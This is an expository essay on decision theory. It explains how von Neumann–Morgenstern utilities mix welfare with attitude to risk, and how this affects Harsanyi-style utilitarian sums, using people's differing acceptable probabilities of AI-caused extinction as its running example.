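# How von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities mix attitude to risk with welfare weight, and what this does to utilitarian sums over AI catastrophe risk

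## How choices between gambles become utility numbers

A von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function describes what a person wants in terms of the gambles they would accept. It assigns a number to every outcome so that, if each outcome's number is multiplied by its probability and the results are added up, the person prefers the gamble with the higher total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked this out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and it remains the standard way for economists to describe choice under risk.

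Economists and philosophers also add these numbers up across people to judge what is best for a society, a practice the economist John Harsanyi began in the 1950s. Advanced AI is a hard case for such a sum. It might bring enormous prosperity or kill everyone, and people differ greatly in how large a chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for that prosperity. Those differences affect the total of their vNM utilities, but it isn't obvious what the differences measure.

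### From indifference to a number

The best outcome under consideration gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. To find a person's utility for an outcome in between, we offer them a choice between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. The person takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and turns it down when p is close to 0. At some value of p in between, the person doesn't care either way, and that value is the outcome's utility.

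The philosopher Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, gives the example of someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit. If she is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 75% chance of an apple and a 25% chance of citrus fruit, the banana has utility 0.75 on a scale from 0 for the citrus fruit to 1 for the apple. The higher the chance of an apple she demands, the less she will risk to trade up from the banana, which suggests that she doesn't think the apple is much better.

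So far this only gives numbers to single outcomes. Why should the number for a gamble be the average of the numbers for its outcomes? Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show that the answer is little more than repeated substitution. Suppose the banana has utility 0.75 and a plum has utility 0.25, and consider a coin flip between the two. The person finds the banana exactly as good as a 75% chance of the apple, and the plum exactly as good as a 25% chance of it, with citrus fruit as the alternative in both cases. Swap these in. The coin flip turns into a gamble with only two possible prizes, in which the overall chance of the apple is half of 75% plus half of 25%, or 50%. The coin flip therefore has utility 0.50, which is also the average of 0.75 and 0.25. In general, a gamble that yields outcomes O₁, O₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … has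 the expected utility

p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

and nobody had to measure satisfaction, or anything else inside the person's head, to get there.

### The catastrophe gamble

The AI case needs only three outcomes. In catastrophe (K), AI causes human extinction. In the status quo (Q), the world carries on roughly as it is. In AI success (G), AI brings great and lasting prosperity. The choice is between keeping Q and taking the catastrophe gamble, which yields G with probability 1 − δ and K with probability δ.

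Two people face this choice. The enthusiast would accept the gamble if the chance of catastrophe is at most 50%, and the skeptic only if it is at most 2%. We call these figures their personal cutoffs. If K has utility 0 and G has utility 1 for both people, the gamble has expected utility 1 − δ. Each person accepts it when 1 − δ is at least the utility of Q, so the utility of Q is 1 minus the personal cutoff, which is 0.50 for the enthusiast and 0.98 for the skeptic.

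The computer scientist Aaronson gives a real example of a 2% cutoff in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. His "Faust parameter" is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he says it might be as high as 0.02. This cutoff expresses a preference, and someone could combine it with any belief about how large the risk actually is. Some readers nevertheless mistook it for Aaronson's estimate of how likely AI is to cause such a catastrophe. When he went on to estimate the chance that the generative AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction, he also arrived at about 2%. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses the Faust parameter to measure how much extinction risk from AI a person finds acceptable, and treats it as a matter of individual judgement.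 He declines to state his own, except to say that it is far below the current level of risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

Häggström also warns against applying such a cutoff to one AI release after another. If every release carries a 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. The catastrophe gamble is therefore best read as a single decision about the whole venture, with δ as the total risk.

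The enthusiast and the skeptic agree on δ throughout. If both put it at 10%, the enthusiast says yes and the skeptic says no, and no further fact about AI would settle their disagreement. Assuming a shared δ is a big idealization. Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* explains that economists use "risk" for cases like roulette, where everyone uses the same probabilities, and "uncertainty" for cases like horse races, where the probabilities typically vary from person to person. AI looks much more like the horse race, and Häggström says that nobody has reliable estimates of the probability of catastrophe from releasing a new model. The idealization is still useful because real disputes about AI mix disagreements over facts with disagreements over values, and a shared δ leaves only the disagreements over values.

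### The axioms

The construction works only for someone whose preferences hang together in certain ways. In plain words, the standard conditions are these:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
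- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A (and otherwise C) is better than the same chance of B (and otherwise C), whatever C may be.

The theory also assumes that only the final probabilities matter, which some authors count as a fifth axiom. A gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles is therefore worth the same as a simple gamble with the same final probabilities. The coin flip between banana and plum relied on this assumption.

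Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person who meets these conditions has a utility function of the kind described above. The converse also holds. In *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, a formalized treatment of the result, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) describe the conditions as necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function to exist.

Transitivity has few opponents. Someone who would swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C, would then pay to swap C back for A, and would end up holding A again with less money. Completeness is more doubtful, especially when the options include human extinction. Stefánsson finds the axiom compelling when the options resemble one another, as pension plans do, and much less so when they include things like curing cancer and eradicating poverty. He also cites the game theorist Robert Aumann, who denied that rationality requires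 definite preferences between highly hypothetical gambles that a person will never face. A person might reasonably have no exact cutoff for human extinction, only a range of probabilities over which they don't know what they prefer. By stipulation, the enthusiast and the skeptic each have an exact cutoff.

Continuity excludes people who would refuse any chance of catastrophe, however small. Such a person has a cutoff of zero, so the formula gives Q a utility of 1, the same as G, even though the person thinks G is better. No vNM utility function can represent these preferences. The usual reply is that hardly anyone has them. Stefánsson notes that many people say they would never accept a chance of death for £10, yet they would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped. Häggström makes a similar point about global catastrophe. Crossing a street has some tiny chance, which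 he puts above 10⁻³⁰, of setting off a chain of events that ends in one. People therefore already accept some positive δ for trivial benefits, and the remaining question is how large a δ they would accept for G.

Independence has drawn the most criticism, largely because of an example by the French economist Maurice Allais. People choose between £2,400 for certain and a draw from 34 tickets, of which 33 pay £2,500 and one pays nothing. Many take the £2,400. Then 66 losing tickets are added to each side, so the choice is between a 34% chance of £2,400 and a 33% chance of £2,500. Many of the people who took the sure £2,400 now go for the larger prize. Under independence, the extra tickets should make no difference, because they are identical on both sides. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, made these choices and then decided that he had made a mistake. Some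 philosophers think the choices are not a mistake. According to Stefánsson, the dominant view among economists is that the theory may fail to describe how people choose but still describes how they ought to choose.

A skeptic with Allais's preferences, which violate independence, could still have a cutoff of exactly 2% for the catastrophe gamble. But 0.98 would then describe only that one indifference, and would not predict her other choices, such as between a coin flip over Q and K and some gamble over G and K.

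### Why only the zero and the unit are free

Setting K = 0 and G = 1 was arbitrary. How much else is? Suppose that v is some other function whose expected value also ranks the skeptic's gambles correctly. She is indifferent between Q and a 98% chance of G with a 2% chance of K, so v has to satisfy

v(Q) = 0.98 v(G) + 0.02 v(K).

v(K) and v(G) can be any numbers, as long as v(G) is higher, and v(Q) then follows. If v(K) = −98 and v(G) = 2, for example, then v(Q) = 0. The gamble offers a gain of 2 against a loss of 98, so it is worth taking only if δ is at most 2%, the same cutoff as with any other choice of numbers.

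The same argument works for every outcome, not just Q. If u is the original function, the new one is v = a·u + b, where a is the distance between G and K on the new scale and b is the new number for K. Mongin and Pivato state the general result that replacements of this form, with a > 0, are the only ones that keep the expected-utility formula intact. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, in where they put zero and in the size of a degree.

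Ratios of utility differences are therefore the same on every permitted scale, although the individual numbers are not. The step from Q up to G is 2% of the distance from K to G for the skeptic and 50% for the enthusiast. Since each person's zero and unit can be set independently of the other's, we can't tell from their choices whether one unit on the skeptic's scale is larger or smaller than one unit on the enthusiast's.

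### What 0.98 could mean

Economists usually work with vNM utility as a curve over money or consumption and read risk aversion off its shape. A person is risk averse in consumption if she would rather have an amount for certain than a gamble with the same average. Take someone with £10,000 whose utility is the square root of her wealth, and offer her a coin flip to win or lose £5,000. Her average wealth would still be £10,000, but her expected utility would fall from 100 to about 96.6, the same as if she had £9,330 for certain. She turns the gamble down, and would pay up to £670 to avoid it. The curve flattens as wealth rises, so each extra pound adds less utility than the one before.

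Welfare, by contrast, is how good an outcome is for a person, and the sizes of welfare differences don't depend on any gamble. The corresponding notion for what people want is strength of preference, which is how much more someone wants one thing than another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several ways to measure welfare differences without using risk, though each needs its own assumptions. One is to ask whether moving from outcome K to outcome Q would be a bigger improvement than moving from Q to G. Another is to ask how many years in one condition are as good as a single year in a better one.

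Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, this makes sense only if welfare comes in quantities that can be compared between people. We can sum vNM utilities in the same way, by putting each person's utility function on some scale, adding the numbers, and ranking gambles by the expected total. The social cutoff is the highest δ at which the total still favours the catastrophe gamble, and it depends on the scales. The total is a total of welfare only if the numbers measure welfare.

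The problem is that the skeptic's 0.98 could describe two very different people. One thinks life as it is already has nearly everything worth having, so G would add only a little to Q, and she won't risk everything for that. The other thinks G would be a vast improvement, as far above Q as Q is above extinction, but she hates to gamble with what humanity already has. Both have a cutoff of 2%, so both get 0.98. They make the same choice in every gamble over K, Q and G, so further questions about such gambles could not tell them apart. Stefánsson describes critics of the theory who make the same point with two people who insist that they value each extra pound equally. One is eager to flip a coin for £100 and the other refuses, simply because the first enjoys gambling and the second detests it. The vNM method has to give them differently shaped curves, as if they disagreed about what money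 is worth. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew this, and wrote that within their framework a separate "specific utility of gambling" could not "be formulated free of contradiction". This may not matter to an economist who only wants to predict choices, since both versions of the skeptic will do the same thing. But someone adding up welfare would want to know which of the two she is, because the first stands to gain very little from AI success and the second a great deal.

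## How welfare and attitude to risk combine in one utility curve

One version of the skeptic thinks Q is nearly as good as G, and the other hates to gamble. To keep these two explanations apart, we can write a person's vNM utility as

u = φ(w)

where w is the welfare of an outcome for that person and φ (the Greek letter phi) is an increasing function that converts welfare into vNM utility. If φ is a straight line, the person ranks gambles by their expected welfare, so she is neutral to risk in welfare. If φ flattens out as welfare rises, she would rather have the expected welfare for certain than take the gamble, so she is averse to risk in welfare. If φ gets steeper, she would rather gamble.

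The function w has to meet a different test from u, one that doesn't involve gambles. The decision analysts Dyer and Sarin (1981) state it in *Relative Risk Aversion*: w(A) − w(B) is larger than w(C) − w(D) exactly when the person's preference for A over B is stronger than her preference for C over D. As with u, the zero and unit of w are arbitrary. Changing them rescales φ but doesn't affect whether it flattens.

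Dyer and Sarin give the example of someone who likes three oranges for certain exactly as much as a coin flip between eight oranges and none. The coin flip yields four oranges on average, so by the usual definition she is risk averse. But suppose that going from no oranges to three matters to her as much as going from three to eight. Three oranges then give her half the welfare gain of eight, and the coin flip gives her the same gain on average, so her choice requires no dislike of risk. Dyer and Sarin would call her "relatively risk neutral", meaning neutral relative to her strength of preference.

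### The two sources of curvature

Economists measure how sharply a utility curve bends with the Arrow–Pratt measure, −u''/u', where u' is the slope of the curve at some level of consumption c and u'' is the rate at which the slope changes. The minus sign makes the measure positive when the curve flattens, and dividing by u' cancels the arbitrary unit of u. Pratt showed that the most a person would pay to avoid a small, fair gamble is roughly half the gamble's variance times this measure. If u = √c, the measure is 1/(2c), so someone with £10,000 would pay up to about 25p to avoid a coin flip to win or lose £100.

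To see what goes into this number, substitute u = φ(w) and differentiate with respect to c. The chain rule gives

u' = φ'(w) · w'

u'' = φ'(w) · w'' + φ''(w) · (w')²

and dividing the second line by the first, then changing the sign, gives

−u''/u' = −w''/w' + w' · (−φ''/φ').

The first term on the right, −w''/w', measures only how quickly the welfare from an extra pound falls as the person gets richer. It would be the same if she never faced a gamble. If every pound adds the same welfare, this term is zero.

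The second term contains her attitude to risk in welfare, −φ''/φ', which is the Arrow–Pratt measure with welfare in place of money. This measure is per unit of welfare, while the left-hand side is per pound, so it is multiplied by w', the number of units of welfare that an extra pound buys. When an extra pound buys little welfare, a gamble over pounds puts little welfare at stake, so even a strong aversion to risk in welfare adds little to her aversion to risk in money.

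Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, derives the same equation for u''/u', so his signs are the reverse of these and aversion is a negative number. He illustrates the effect of w' with two gambles. A coin flip between owning nothing and owning $10,000 involves a huge risk in welfare, while one between $100,000 and $110,000 involves very little, though the spread in dollars is the same. Someone who strongly dislikes risk in welfare might swap the first gamble for a sum not far above zero, yet want almost the full average of $105,000 for the second, even though her attitude to risk in welfare is the same in both cases. Dyer and Sarin make the related point that someone with a fixed aversion to risk in welfare and diminishing marginal welfare can become less risk averse about money as she gets richer.

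The two terms can also have opposite signs. Suppose w = √c and φ(w) = w². Then u = c, and the person ranks money gambles by their average payoff, so she is risk neutral in the textbook sense. But the first term is 1/(2c) and the second is −1/(2c). Each extra pound adds less to her welfare than the one before, and she likes risk in welfare just enough to offset this.

### Four explanations of the same choices

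Suppose a person's vNM utility is √c, where c is her consumption. She is indifferent between 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100, since √25 is 5 and so is the average of √0 and √100. The gamble's average payoff is 50, so she would give up half of it to avoid the risk. One explanation is that her welfare is linear in consumption (w = c) and she is averse to risk in welfare (φ(w) = √w). Another is that her welfare is √c and she is neutral to risk in welfare.

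These are the two simplest of four explanations that Dietrich gives for a single concave utility curve. In another, marginal welfare diminishes slightly and the person is slightly averse to risk in welfare. In the last, each extra pound adds more welfare than the one before, but she is so averse to risk in welfare that her utility curve flattens anyway. The following functions all produce √c:

| Explanation | w | φ(w) | −w''/w' | w'·(−φ''/φ') | Halfway point |
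| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant marginal welfare, aversion to risk in welfare | c | w^(1/2) | 0 | 1/(2c) | 50 |
| Diminishing marginal welfare, neutrality | c^(1/2) | w | 1/(2c) | 0 | 25 |
| Slightly diminishing marginal welfare, slight aversion | c^(3/4) | w^(2/3) | 1/(4c) | 1/(4c) | 39.7 |
| Increasing marginal welfare, strong aversion | c² | w^(1/4) | −1/c | 3/(2c) | 70.7 |

In every row the two terms add up to 1/(2c). The halfway point is the amount of consumption whose welfare is midway between that of 0 and that of 100. If this person could tell us her halfway point, we could rule out at least three of the rows. But we can't infer it from her choices between gambles, because it depends on the sizes of welfare differences.

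The same is true of any welfare function w that rises with consumption, not just √c. Each level of welfare comes from one amount of consumption, so we can define φ of that welfare as the vNM utility of that amount. Then φ(w(c)) = u(c) for every c, so w and φ together predict exactly the choices that the person makes. Asking her about more gambles will measure u more precisely, but her answers will still be compatible with every w that puts the outcomes in the right order. To narrow down w further, we need an assumption about φ, such as the one Dietrich uses to infer welfare from choices, or some other kind of evidence.

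Once the halfway point is known, though, the split is easy to calculate. Bell and Raiffa (1988), in *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion*, consider someone who is indifferent between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $5,000. The gamble's average payoff is $2,500, which is $1,000 more than the certain amount. They describe two concerns that could each explain some or all of this gap. The first $2,500 may matter much more to the person than the second $2,500, which they call "strength of preference", or the uncertainty may make her nervous, which they call "intrinsic risk aversion".

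Dyer and Sarin compare the sure amount with the halfway point in welfare. Suppose the person says that going from $0 to $2,000 matters as much to her as going from $2,000 to $5,000. If she were neutral to risk in welfare, she would accept $2,000 in place of the gamble, so diminishing marginal value accounts for $500 of the gap between the gamble's average of $2,500 and the $1,500 she actually accepts. Dyer and Sarin call the other $500 the "relative risk premium". If the halfway point were $1,500, this premium would be zero. If it were $1,200, she would like risk in welfare even though she is risk averse about money.

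Calling the second part "attitude to risk" assumes that it contains nothing else. Pivato (2010), in *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, suggests defining a person's risk preference as the deviation between the vNM function and the "true" utility function. φ is then a residual, so anything we leave out of w will show up in it. If w omits the anxiety of waiting for a gamble's result, for example, that anxiety will look like an attitude to risk, even though it plausibly makes a person's life worse.

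### Two stories about the skeptic

The curvature equation requires a quantity, such as consumption, that can change in small steps. K, Q and G aren't amounts of anything, but we can still apply u = φ(w) to the catastrophe gamble because it only requires each outcome to have some level of welfare.

In the first story, the enthusiast and the skeptic agree about how good the outcomes are. For both of them, catastrophe has welfare 0, the status quo 50 and AI success 100. The enthusiast is neutral to risk in welfare, so his utility for Q is 0.50 and his personal cutoff is 50%. The skeptic is averse to it, with

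φ(w) = 1 − (1 − w/100)^5.64.

This function is 0 at K and 1 at G. At Q it is 1 − 0.5^5.64, or 0.98, so her cutoff is 2%. The curve is about 25 times as steep at K as at Q, so avoiding a fall to the bottom of the scale matters far more in her choices than rising above the middle.

In the second story, the skeptic is neutral to risk in welfare, like the enthusiast, but disagrees with him about the outcomes. For her, catastrophe has welfare 0, the status quo 98 and AI success 100. Since φ is now a straight line, her utility for Q is again 0.98.

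Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The gamble then has expected utility 0.90, which is less than 0.98, so the skeptic turns it down in both stories. In the first story, she turns down an increase in expected welfare from 50 to 90. In the second, the gamble would lower her expected welfare from 98 to 90, so she is right to refuse even if expected welfare is all that matters. Her choices in the two stories also match for every other δ, because the three utilities are the same in both. Yet AI success would raise her welfare by 50 units in the first story and by 2 in the second.

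A fourth outcome wouldn't help us tell the two stories apart. Suppose a world poorer than ours has welfare 25 for the skeptic in the first story. Then φ(25) is about 0.80, and she would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to about 20% for a chance to get from that world to G. She would make the same choice in the second story, without any aversion to risk in welfare, if the poorer world had welfare 80. So the fact that she is bolder when she has less to lose doesn't reveal her attitude to risk in welfare.

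The exponent 5.64 has no special significance either. With only three outcomes, φ has to equal 0.98 at Q, but the rest of the curve is open. Dyer and Sarin report an argument by Bell and Raiffa that a rational person's aversion to risk in welfare should be constant, so that −φ''/φ' is the same at every level. φ would then be an exponential curve, which also gives 0.98 at Q if −φ''/φ' is about 0.078. With the power function above, this aversion grows as welfare approaches 100. The two curves agree about K, Q and G, but for the poorer world the exponential curve gives a cutoff of about 14% instead of 20%.

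Other explanations are possible too. Q could have a welfare of 80 for the skeptic, with a milder aversion to risk in welfare, or 99, with a slight liking for such risk. The enthusiast's choices are just as ambiguous. Perhaps he also thinks the status quo is worth 98 out of 100, and accepts a 50% chance of extinction because he loves to gamble. This is hard to believe because of what we know about people in general, but his choices are compatible with it.

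Dietrich points out that choices reveal a person's welfare only if she is pursuing her own welfare, and someone who refuses to gamble with human extinction is presumably thinking of other people too. It may be better to read her w as strength of preference. The two stories still work in the same way, but the 50 units or 2 units then measure how much better the world satisfies her preferences, which may differ from how much better her own life goes.

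### How the two came apart

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should maximize their expected welfare (*emolumentum*, which translators turned into "utility") instead of their expected wealth. This explained why a sensible person might refuse a gamble that is favourable in money, since the pounds she could win would do less for her than the pounds she could lose. His proposal makes φ a straight line. Dietrich objects that Bernoulli solved only half of the problem, because he rightly measured risk in welfare but took for granted that people should be neutral towards it. Bernoulli's defenders deny that he left anything unsolved, because they doubt that welfare has a size that φ could distort.

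In the nineteenth century, Jevons, Walras, Marshall and other economists popularized the idea of diminishing marginal utility, that each further unit of a good brings less utility. By "utility" they meant something like w, without reference to gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later used the same word for a number they derived from gambles, and Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt built the modern theory of risk aversion on that number in the 1960s.

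Arrow and Pratt called the whole of −u''/u' "risk aversion". Dietrich finds nothing wrong with their mathematics, but thinks the name has caused confusion because it hides the part that comes from welfare. In the textbook usage, the person with the oranges is risk averse by definition, whatever she feels about risk. Some theorists have since moved attitude to risk out of the utility curve altogether and into the way people weight probabilities, which would leave u as a measure of welfare.

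Dyer and Sarin published their article on the separation in 1982. Bell and Raiffa's chapter came out in 1988, but they were working on the separation by 1979, in a manuscript that Dyer and Sarin cite. Both pairs had practical reasons. Bell and Raiffa observed that analysts often work out what their clients want by asking about gambles, which makes many clients uncomfortable, while other analysts ask questions that don't mention gambles and then use the answers to guide risky decisions. Neither practice is safe unless we know how u and w are related.

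Dyer and Sarin concede that u alone is enough to rank one person's gambles. They wanted to separate welfare from attitude to risk partly to explain behaviour. Experiments had suggested that people are risk averse about gains and risk seeking about losses, and Dyer and Sarin conjectured that w might explain this switch entirely, with a constant attitude to risk in welfare.

Dyer and Sarin also wanted to separate w from φ when combining several people's judgements. If different experts supply the utility functions for different parts of a decision, the result may mix the experts' differing attitudes to risk rather than reflect the decision maker's. Dyer and Sarin would ask the experts only for w, then apply a single φ that either the experts agree on or the decision maker supplies.

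Sums across people have the same problem, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose the skeptic from the first story and the enthusiast each have a welfare of 50 in one certain outcome, while in another she has 80 and he has 45. The second outcome has more total welfare, 125 against 100. But if we add vNM utilities, with K at 0 and G at 1 for each person, the first outcome has the higher total, 1.48 against 1.45. The skeptic's φ is almost flat above 50, so her gain of 30 units of welfare adds only 0.02 to the total, while the enthusiast's loss of 5 units subtracts 0.05.

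Neither of them faces any risk here, yet the skeptic's attitude to risk determines which outcome has the higher total. Dyer and Sarin prove a general result of this kind. Suppose a group compares sure outcomes by adding up strengths of preference, and compares gambles by adding up vNM utilities. The two rules are consistent only if every member is neutral to risk in welfare, which Dyer and Sarin call "an extremely strong requirement".

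## How Harsanyi's theorem adds utilities and where the weights come from

The usual argument for adding up vNM utilities in spite of this problem is a theorem that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived from three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the vNM axioms.
- Society's preferences between gambles satisfy them too.
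- Society follows unanimous preference. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. If someone prefers one gamble and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it as well. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

"Society" can be a government, or just someone who is judging what would be best overall. Given these assumptions, society's vNM utility W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities,

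W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

with positive weights a₁, a₂ and so on. The constant b makes no difference to any comparison. Harsanyi's original proof used only the part of the Pareto principle about indifference, which allows zero or even negative weights. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, he already suggested the stronger version in a footnote.

### Why the sum has to be linear

None of the assumptions involves addition. To show where it comes from, we adapt a proof by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk to the enthusiast and the skeptic. Suppose for the moment that the two live on separate planets, that each planet gets K, Q or G, and that each person cares only about their own planet. Let W(Q, K) be society's utility when the enthusiast's planet gets Q and the skeptic's gets K, and set W(K, K) to 0.

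Now compare two coin flips. In one, both planets get Q on heads and both get K on tails. In the other, heads gives Q to the enthusiast's planet and K to the skeptic's, and tails does the reverse. Each person has an even chance of Q or K in both cases, so neither of them cares which coin flip takes place. By the Pareto principle, society doesn't care either. Since society's utility for a gamble is an expected value,

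½W(Q, Q) + ½W(K, K) = ½W(Q, K) + ½W(K, Q)

and therefore W(Q, Q) = W(Q, K) + W(K, Q). The value of Q for both people is the sum of its values for each of them alone.

The enthusiast is indifferent between Q and a 50% chance of G with K otherwise. If the skeptic's planet gets K regardless, the skeptic has no preference here, so society is indifferent too and W(Q, K) = 0.50 · W(G, K). By the same reasoning, W(K, Q) = 0.98 · W(K, G). Putting these together gives

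W(Q, Q) = 0.50 · W(G, K) + 0.98 · W(K, G).

The numbers 0.50 and 0.98 are the two people's vNM utilities for Q, and the weights are the numbers that multiply them. The same steps work for any other pair of outcomes. On the scale from K = 0 to G = 1, a person's utility for an outcome is the probability of G, with K otherwise, that they find just as good as that outcome. So if society's utility is linear in probabilities, it must also be linear in people's utilities.

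d’Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, give a shorter and more general argument. Once society's ranking depends only on the list of people's utilities, a gamble between two options has a list that is the average of the options' lists, weighted by probability. Society's utility for the gamble must be the same average of its utilities for the options. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property for all lists and all probabilities.

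The two coin flips offer each person the same chances, but the first leaves both planets equally well off however it lands, while the second leaves one planet fine and the other dead. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the first even though neither inhabitant does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several critics of the theorem who accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but deny it for gambles. Others, starting with the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, deny that society has to satisfy independence. If two people have an equal claim to something that can't be divided, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them, even if society is indifferent about who gets it.

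The separate planets are only a convenience. Harsanyi's own proof also assumed that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another, though he made this explicit only in 1992. Extinction kills the enthusiast and the skeptic together, so in reality (G, K) cannot happen. Later proofs do without the assumption, but the weights may then not be unique. For example, if two people both have a cutoff of 2%, their utilities for K, Q and G are identical, and we can divide the weight between them in any way without changing the total.

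The assumption of a shared δ is much harder to give up. Suppose the enthusiast puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% and the skeptic puts it at 1%. Each figure is below that person's cutoff, so both want to take the gamble. But a society that puts the chance at 20% and has a cutoff of 10% would refuse, against the wishes of everyone in it. Mongin and Pivato present a general theorem that if two people have different utilities but agree about at least one pair of options, society can satisfy the axioms and the Pareto principle only if the two also have the same probabilities. People disagree about both utilities and probabilities when it comes to AI, so Harsanyi's argument applies only after we idealize away their disagreement about probabilities.

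Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately when society violates the Pareto principle only slightly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) considers a society that may prefer y to x even though everyone likes x at least as much as y, as long as the difference in society's utility is never more than ε. Society's utility is then always within ε/2 of some weighted sum with no negative weights, but the result doesn't determine what the weights are.

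### What the theorem leaves open

Back on a single planet, the only outcomes are K, Q and G for everyone. Put both people's utilities on the scale from K = 0 to G = 1 and choose weights that add up to 1, with a for the enthusiast and 1 − a for the skeptic. Society's utility for Q is 0.50a + 0.98(1 − a), and the social cutoff is

0.50a + 0.02(1 − a).

The theorem allows any positive weights, so the social cutoff can be anywhere between 2% and 50%. The Pareto principle alone implies this range, since the enthusiast and the skeptic agree about the gamble whenever δ is below 2% or above 50%.

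The weights come from society's own preferences. If society has a cutoff of 10%, we can solve for a and find that it gives the enthusiast a weight of 1/6 and the skeptic 5/6. If it has no cutoff, the theorem can't provide one. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi thought that a society that meets his conditions must act as if it compared people's utilities, even when it lacks the facts to do so. He compared this with betting, where a rational person has to act as if they had a probability for everything.

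It is tempting to say that the weights should simply be equal. But each person's vNM utility has an arbitrary unit. We can multiply the skeptic's utility by ten and divide her weight by ten, from 5/6 to 1/12, and every total remains the same. So a weight means nothing until we know the unit that it applies to, and neither does the equality of two weights. With both people on the scale from 0 to 1, equal weights give a social cutoff of 26%. If we first multiply the skeptic's utility by ten, equal weights give

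(0.50 + 10 × 0.02) / 11

or about 6.4%. Both calculations use the same preferences and add them up without favouring anyone explicitly. If we multiply her utility by five instead, equal weights give exactly the 10% that we started with. For any cutoff strictly between 2% and 50%, there is a scale on which the weights are equal.

According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi recognized in 1955 that the weights depend on which utility functions one chooses, and that different observers could therefore weight people differently. He later proposed choosing the functions so that the weights come out equal. Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the theorem justifies this, and regret that he gave up his earlier insight, which they consider better. Nascimento's approximate version of the theorem explicitly leaves the same choice open. The common ways of normalizing people's utilities all lead to the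 same class of weighted sums, so we can't use the theorem to choose among them.

### One set of preferences or many

The theorem also leaves the weights open because it applies to one fixed list of utility functions, which social choice theorists call a profile. Suppose the skeptic becomes bolder and her personal cutoff rises to 20%. The theorem still applies to the new profile, but society could now give her a weight of 1/10 instead of 5/6. Amartya Sen objected that a rule whose weights can change with the utilities is not an axiomatic basis for utilitarianism.

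Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answers this objection with a version of the theorem that covers many profiles. He considers a rule that produces a social ranking for every possible profile of vNM utilities, and adds the condition that society's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two options. This condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is unrelated to the vNM independence axiom. Together with Harsanyi's assumptions, it yields a single set of weights for all profiles, unique up to a common scale factor.

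We can then also require anonymity, which means that the social ranking stays the same if people exchange utility functions, as when the enthusiast and the skeptic swap theirs. This makes the weights equal. Anonymity can't even be stated for a single profile, because the exchange produces a different profile. Mongin notes that authors who simply assume symmetry at this stage are assuming something that could hold "only by mere chance". d'Aspremont and Mongin don't need the full range of profiles. They keep everyone's preferences fixed and vary only the numbers that represent them, which is enough to add anonymity and derive an unweighted sum.

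Anonymity gives equal weight to the utility numbers we put into the sum. If we multiply the skeptic's utilities by ten, she gets ten times the influence. So before adding, someone has to decide that one unit of her utility is as large as one unit of the enthusiast's.

Mongin shows that if we can rescale each person's utility separately without changing the social ranking, and the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives hold, then one person must be a dictator. Suppose the enthusiast and the skeptic both have positive weight and disagree about two options. We could then multiply the loser's utility by a number large enough to reverse the total. That would change the ranking, which contradicts the assumption, so only one of them can have any weight. Setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1 avoids dictatorship, but then the comparison of two options also depends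 on which other outcomes are possible.

### Equal weights and equal welfare

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider a more demanding kind of impartiality, which applies when welfare levels can be compared between people. It requires that two outcomes be equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This requirement conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem if people differ in their attitudes to risk in welfare.

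Suppose the enthusiast and the skeptic are again on separate planets and agree that catastrophe has welfare 0, the status quo 50 and AI success 100. Let a and b be their respective weights when each utility is scaled from K = 0 to G = 1. It should make no difference which of them gets welfare 100 while the other gets 0, so a = b. It should also make no difference which of them gets 50 while the other gets 0, so 0.50a = 0.98b. No positive weights satisfy both equations. If gains from 0 to 100 count equally, the skeptic's gain from 0 to 50 counts almost twice as much as the enthusiast's, and any other scale also counts some equal welfare gains unequally.

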